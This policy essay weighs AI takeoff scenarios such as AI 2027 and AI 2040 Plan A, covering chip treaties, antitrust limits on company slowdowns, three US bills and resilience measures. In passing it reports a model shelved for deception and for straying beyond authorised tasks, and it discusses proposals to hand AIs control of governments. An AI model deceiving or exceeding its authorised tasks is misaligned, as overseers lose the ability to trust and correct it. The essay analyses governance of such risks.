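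Each step could seem sensible at the time. A company that replaces its staff can undercut one that doesn't, and a government that taxes data centres has less reason to educate workers. The effects would also reinforce each other, because rich AI companies could lobby for laws that made the state even less dependent on voters. Kokotajlo expresses a similar worry in his interview with Rodriguez, where he says governments would have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

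The examples of oil-rich countries and pensioners suggest that people can keep their influence even when a country doesn't depend on their labour, if they already have strong political rights. Many countries that live on oil money have rulers who need little from their citizens and give them little say, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Rich democracies also look after pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. These examples are not conclusive, because Norway still needs its workers, pensioners have working relatives, and no country has yet been able to do without nearly everyone's labour.

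If Kulveit and colleagues are right, closing the gap between AI and institutions would not be enough. A welfare office that quickly automated all its decisions would not lag behind AI, but it might be worse for the people who depend on it.

### Changing the goal

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that companies competing for profit in an economy built around growth are unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing. They also claim that AI developed in such an economy would itself be trained to pursue endless growth. This claim is weak, because companies train models on particular tasks, not on GDP. More plausibly, companies choose which tasks to automate based on profit.

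Their most useful evidence is a comparison of 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs that machines could most easily do tended to be the least satisfying. In estimates from 2023, after the arrival of large language models, this pattern weakened or reversed, and satisfying jobs such as teaching and therapy were now exposed to AI. This undermines the hope that AI will mainly take work nobody enjoys, although exposure doesn't mean that AI will replace the people doing these jobs.

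O'Neill and colleagues also believe that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, which seems to contradict Stevenson. Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure income gains in dollars or as a proportion of income. An extra $1,000 adds little to a rich person's satisfaction, as Stevenson also finds, but a takeoff might double incomes repeatedly.

They prefer guaranteed jobs in areas such as mental health support and environmental repair to a basic income, which they fear would leave a "meaning vacuum". Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* also calls for governments to steer AI towards improving jobs and to create new jobs where AI destroys old ones. The evidence on mortality supports them, but the Japanese survey suggests that unpaid roles can give people a purpose too, and a job that everyone knew a machine could do better might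 not give them one.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring wellbeing directly. Its "Return on Flourishing" compares how people fare with and without an AI system and weighs the difference against the system's costs and risks. It covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Gains in one area can't hide a serious loss in another, so a company couldn't use higher pay to excuse making its staff lonely. The researchers have not yet tested the method in a field trial, and somebody would still have to decide how much each area counts.

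Ruan and colleagues found few studies of how AI affects relationships. In one, people used either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic one ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people and more likely to go back to the chatbot. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* points out that developers can easily count how long someone spends on a website, but have a much harder time finding out whether that time was good for the person's relationships.

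Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would go further and design AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalistic, with a company deciding what a good life is and nudging a billion users towards it, so they would let people and communities choose the goals. That reduces the danger, though some people may sincerely choose a chatbot that flatters them over one that helps them flourish.

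### Would social life change the forecast?

The strongest reason for leaving these subjects out of AI 2027 is that survival comes first. The AI Futures Project thinks the race to superintelligence could easily kill everyone, and job satisfaction wouldn't matter if everyone died in 2030. This reason is weaker for AI 2040, where people survive and have to live with the results.

Wellbeing is also hard to forecast. The AI 2027 team says its biggest error about 2026 was its prediction of public attention to AI. The LEAP panel did forecast life satisfaction, but the average stays near 5.5 in every scenario, so it is of little use to anyone choosing between them. Death rates, time spent with friends and the number of volunteers might be more informative.

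Adding social details would also make the whole scenario less likely to come true. But the writer could publish those details as separate conditional forecasts, as the LEAP researchers do. Readers could then check each forecast and reject one without rejecting the rest.

Social effects belong in the main forecast when they could change the speed of AI development or who controls it. Elections are the clearest case, and their influence depends heavily on when they fall. In AI 2027, the takeoff runs from March to December 2027, between the midterm elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028, so voters have no regular chance to replace Congress or the president during it. If the same takeoff began in February 2028, it would end during the presidential election. In AI 2040, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 campaign, according to a summary of the AI Futures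 Project's scenario, and the international deal follows in 2029.

Protest could matter even in a short takeoff. In AI 2027, a march of 10,000 people in Washington has no visible effect, but the later decision about Agent-4 depends on two members of a ten-person committee. A much larger protest, or a walkout by OpenBrain's researchers, could plausibly persuade two members.

People can also refuse to use AI or oppose data centres near their homes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* warns that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist. Customers who refuse to buy AI would reduce the revenue that pays for a company's chips, though they wouldn't directly slow its research. Enough local opposition to data centres would also slow the growth in computing power, which would delay a takeoff in the AI 2027 team's models.

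## What could narrow the gap between AI and institutions?

Local opposition to data centres would slow AI by accident. Governments and companies could slow it deliberately, so that institutions have less to catch up with. They could also make institutions faster, or accept that some rules will come late and limit the damage in the meantime. The right strategy depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts. A law that needs two years to take effect would come too late in a one-year takeoff but may be adequate in a ten-year one.

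### Slowing AI by treaty

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 scenario, contains the most detailed proposal for slowing AI. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if they had done nothing. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

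The deal works by controlling chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can inspect the factories and license the customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

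*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which everyone first stops training new models. Inspectors could let chips run existing models while checking that nobody uses the chips for training. When training resumes, companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. America and China then jointly raise a limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of top human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

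Public research would remove the secrecy that keeps Congress uninformed in AI 2027. But it would also help cheaters, because a hidden project could use the published algorithms. The team opposes publishing the weights partly for this reason. On its default trajectory, the step from TED-AI to superintelligence takes two months, so a hidden project that obtained a very capable model might finish quickly.

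Proponents of Plan A are fairly sympathetic to stopping AI development altogether, which they call Plan S, but they prefer Plan A because treaties break down. The nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer halt also gives a hidden project more time to succeed.

*Plan A*, a list of open research questions (Larsen, 2026), estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, a takeoff would take about six times as long (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8), so a one-year takeoff would take six years. If the same relationship held for a project with only 1.5% of the computing power, its takeoff would take about 26 times as long, or about 10 times at the low end of the range. That roughly fits the team's view that a hidden project would need more than a decade, although published research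 would shorten that time.

The plan also has to prevent a new race if the deal collapses, so the team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could quickly reach them. Each country would rather destroy its chips than let the other capture them.

Tom Davidson objects that all these new chips are "dry tinder". Regulators would keep them away from dangerous research, but a government could quickly redirect them if the deal failed. Larsen suggests a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. That seems the better choice for anyone who doubts that treaties last, and the team rejects a long halt because of that same doubt.

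America could also stop advanced AI development without waiting for other countries. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist (Fortune, 2026, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*). Acting alone would avoid years of negotiation, but Chinese companies could carry on. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how far behind they are and how cautious their own government is.

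### Forecast, recommendation and consent

Richard Ngo's first complaint is that AI 2040 blurs forecast and recommendation. The AI Futures Project separates the plan it recommends from the effects it predicts, but the story ends with humanity handing control to AIs in 2040, which is a further decision rather than a side effect of earlier ones. Ngo can't tell whether the AI Futures Project considers this the best possible ending, the most realistic good one, or the one most likely to persuade people.

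Ngo has the same objection to the plan's pace of change. Its slowdown still brings five centuries of progress in five years, and he doubts that even enthusiasts for faster AI would choose that. He worries that once safety advocates have endorsed such a pace, anyone who asks for a slower one will look unreasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that slower would be better if possible, and that the question is what is achievable. If the plan rests on the same reasoning, it is a compromise with politics, and it could have marked which parts would change if politics allowed.

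Ngo also thinks the handover is far too abrupt. In the story, AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover follows a year later. Experts might be satisfied by then, but most people would have had no time to understand the change and agree to it. The process also seems to need international regulators to run it, whereas Ngo would let each country's citizens decide how much influence AI should have over them.

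Scott Alexander describes a narrower handover. The AIs get what he calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes final control of nuclear weapons, and human governments continue to make policy. A president could still set taxes but couldn't launch missiles for no reason. Alexander adds that if the AIs then wanted until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time. The narrower handover leaves citizens with less to consent to, but a power to overrule a president would be very hard to take back. Voters would also have only about two years to decide whether they trust AI, while researchers would have about a decade to make it trustworthy.

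Ngo would put more effort into domestic rules first, because a treaty is sturdier when it builds on each country's existing laws. A deal that leaders impose from above could also help them gain power at home. Larsen lists a "domestic-first" plan among the rival plans he would like someone to work out in the same detail.

### Can companies slow down without a law?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

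OpenAI showed real restraint by giving up a product launch. But customers got a newer model within weeks of the original date, and cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research, which is the use a takeoff depends on.

A company that slows its research on its own risks giving the lead to a less careful rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cite this decision in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for AI development to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver.

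On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to supply less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement even if everyone's motives were good. The subscribers may well lose, because publicly supporting a slowdown is very different from agreeing to one. But the suit still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the subject.

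The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a question from a business group in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safe to compare test results, but probably not to agree on a date before which nobody will build a SAR. A similarly limited bill, which the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July, would let AI developers share information about security threats, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour.

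A law that slowed every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, calling for government help. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

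### Writing the rules before they are needed

Legislators can save time during a takeoff by deciding in advance how to respond. Xavier recommends "if-then" rules for public bodies, under which a specified AI ability or type of incident automatically triggers tighter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. People can then debate the rules while there is time, and no vote is needed when an AI starts doing its own research.

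Such a rule depends on the measurement that triggers it. Suppose a law had required a review once AI progress at any company reached twice its old pace. Reasonable analyses of METR's public data on Anthropic gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so the company's lawyers could have argued for months that it was below the threshold. A law can reduce this problem by making the company prove that it is below the threshold, or by using a trigger that is easier to count, such as the number of chips a company uses for research.

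Legislators might also choose the wrong trigger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now in Congress, focuses on "catastrophic risk", defined as the danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That is a sensible way to catch an AI that helps with weapons, but a company could be well into a takeoff without anyone foreseeing such an incident. Xavier would have officials review the rules every three or six months, which would give them two to four chances to correct a bad trigger during a one-year takeoff.

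In the United States, testing AI models is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It also questions whether private assessors should do the tests, because there are only about five leading laboratories and government testers could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

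Supporters of private assessors think they would adapt better than rules fixed in law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, called for competing verifiers who are accountable for results. Competition might make verifiers quick, but also lenient if AI companies can choose who tests them. Credit-rating agencies had that problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

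Delegated powers also save time, because officials can act without waiting for a new law. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). By early December, the force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can drop such a policy as easily as he adopted it, and a voluntary review depends on companies choosing to take part.

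Governments could also use AI to think faster. AI 2040 attributes the public's support for so many sensible policies to trustworthy AI forecasters that advise voters and politicians. More modestly, governments could have AI read the companies' safety reports and point out what had changed since the last one. Xavier stresses that public bodies benefit from AI only if they also reorganise their work, with clear responsibility for decisions and a way to override the AI. A further difficulty is that regulators would probably be renting their AI adviser from one of the companies they regulate.

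### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
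|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
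| What happens if the regulator is slow | A model can go ahead unless someone blocks it | The model waits for its licence | Emergency orders could still stop a model |
| Main obstacle to quick action | Finding enough good assessors | Finding assessors and setting up a licensing office | Most measures start after 18 months |

If a law only lets officials block models, a company can release a model before they act. A licensing law like MONITOR prevents this by making the company wait for approval. Licensing is therefore safer for an institution that is likely to fall behind. But the licence applies only to release, so it would not cover the most dangerous models in AI 2027, which OpenBrain keeps for internal use. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use as well.

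The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to regulating a takeoff directly. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain abilities or the inputs used to develop them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on abilities. If Larsen's estimate is right, cutting research computing to a tenth would lengthen a one-year takeoff to six years.

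The bill's weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed the bill on the first day of a one-year takeoff, those measures would start six months after the takeoff ended. Even at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in three years at the old rate. If the evaluators inside the companies are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have the power to stop a dangerous model well before having a reliable way to find out about one.

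Some delay is hard to avoid because the regulator has to hire people and write standards. Reporting needs much less preparation. A company could tell CAISI within weeks which models it uses internally and what they can do, so Congress could require this reporting at once and leave the standards for later.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, was still an outline when *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November. Congress can draft bills quickly but is slower to vote on them. The first version of FRONTIER took seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the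 summer and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again.

A law passed quickly could also be weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Congress passed a bill like that, it might consider the subject dealt with and not return to it for years.

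### Making late rules less costly

Resilience helps when the first two strategies fail. If hospitals can keep working through a cyberattack, or families can get through a year without a salary, a delay in passing the right law does less harm.

The gap is clearest in software repair, where AI already finds flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. If AI doubles the number of flaws that attackers find, maintainers have to halve the repair time to keep total exposure the same. Governments and large companies could pay the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, give them AI tools for writing and testing repairs, and replace equipment that nobody can update. Releasing updates quickly can also be risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

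Income insurance would do something similar for workers. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which suits someone who will soon find a similar job. This helps much less for the product manager in Citrini's memo, whose pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000. Wage insurance covers part of the difference between a worker's old and new pay for a limited time. If it covered half, it would add $67,500 a year to her new pay, and her income would fall by 37.5% instead of 75%. Covering a million people like her would cost $67.5 billion a year, roughly 0.2% of American output.

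This kind of support can start without a vote. American unemployment benefits already last up to 13 or 20 weeks longer in states where unemployment gets high enough, so the country has a working if-then rule for job losses. But insurance depends on most people keeping their jobs and paying for the few who don't. If most people lost their jobs, as in AI 2040, a government would need to tax something other than wages.

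Slow institutions could also change. To speed up clinical trials, Kapoor and colleagues would ask what stops researchers from replacing some drug tests with computer simulations, and how regulators might have to change. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't see the status quo as a goal in itself.

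Unlike a chip treaty, such reforms would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. They are also slow, because each one involves a different profession with its own rules and interests. Resilience can reduce the damage from a cyberattack, a recession or perhaps an epidemic. Unlike the other strategies, though, it offers much less protection against a superintelligent AI that is actively looking for ways around it.

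### A one-year takeoff and a ten-year one

| Measure | If the takeoff lasts one year | If it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| US–China chip treaty | Too late unless the monitoring technology already exists | Time to negotiate, but the treaty has to last |
| One company delays a release | Gains a few weeks, and research can continue | Little effect |
| Reporting of internal models | Gives officials their only early warning | Helps them write better rules |
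| Capability triggers | Useful if the tests and the law are ready | Useful, with time to correct mistakes |
| Emergency power to halt a model | Can work within days | Useful as a backstop |
| Licences and detailed standards | Probably start after the takeoff ends | Start in time to cover most of it |
| Faster software repair | Useful if it began earlier | Useful throughout |
| Income insurance | Mostly needed afterwards | Needed as jobs disappear |
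| Reform of professions and drug trials | Barely begun | Large benefits |

In a one-year takeoff, governments would have to rely almost entirely on measures already in place when it began. Plan A would stretch a one-year takeoff to ten years, but its monitoring technology would take more than a year to develop. Governments that waited for proof that a takeoff had begun would be left with emergency orders and a crude halt to training. In a ten-year takeoff, they could try ordinary regulation first and keep a treaty in reserve, which is close to what Ngo recommends. Even the EU's AI Act, with its seven-year route to full application, would fit within that time.

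Nobody knows whether to prepare for a fast or a slower takeoff. Lifland gives about a 30% chance that AI will go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. That is too high to ignore, but by the same estimate, a government that prepared only for a fast takeoff would probably be preparing for the wrong scenario.

Several measures would help in a fast or slow takeoff and do little harm if neither comes. Companies could report the models they use internally. Officials could have a narrow emergency power, with a court reviewing each use afterwards. Governments could require developers to prove that they can switch off their systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require this of the largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Researchers could develop equipment for checking compliance with a treaty before anyone has agreed to one. Software repair and automatic income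 support would be useful even without a takeoff, because cyberattacks and recessions happen anyway.

Permanent bans and worldwide chip controls could delay useful medicines, expose trade secrets to foreign inspectors and give governments new powers over everyone's computing. These harms may be worth accepting to prevent a one-year takeoff, but they are much harder to justify if the takeoff was going to last ten years anyway.

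The cheap measures mostly require hiring people. For example, employing 200 government evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.014% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. The evaluators would help in a one-year takeoff only if they were already at work when it began, and if the takeoff lasted ten years, the government would just have hired them a little early.
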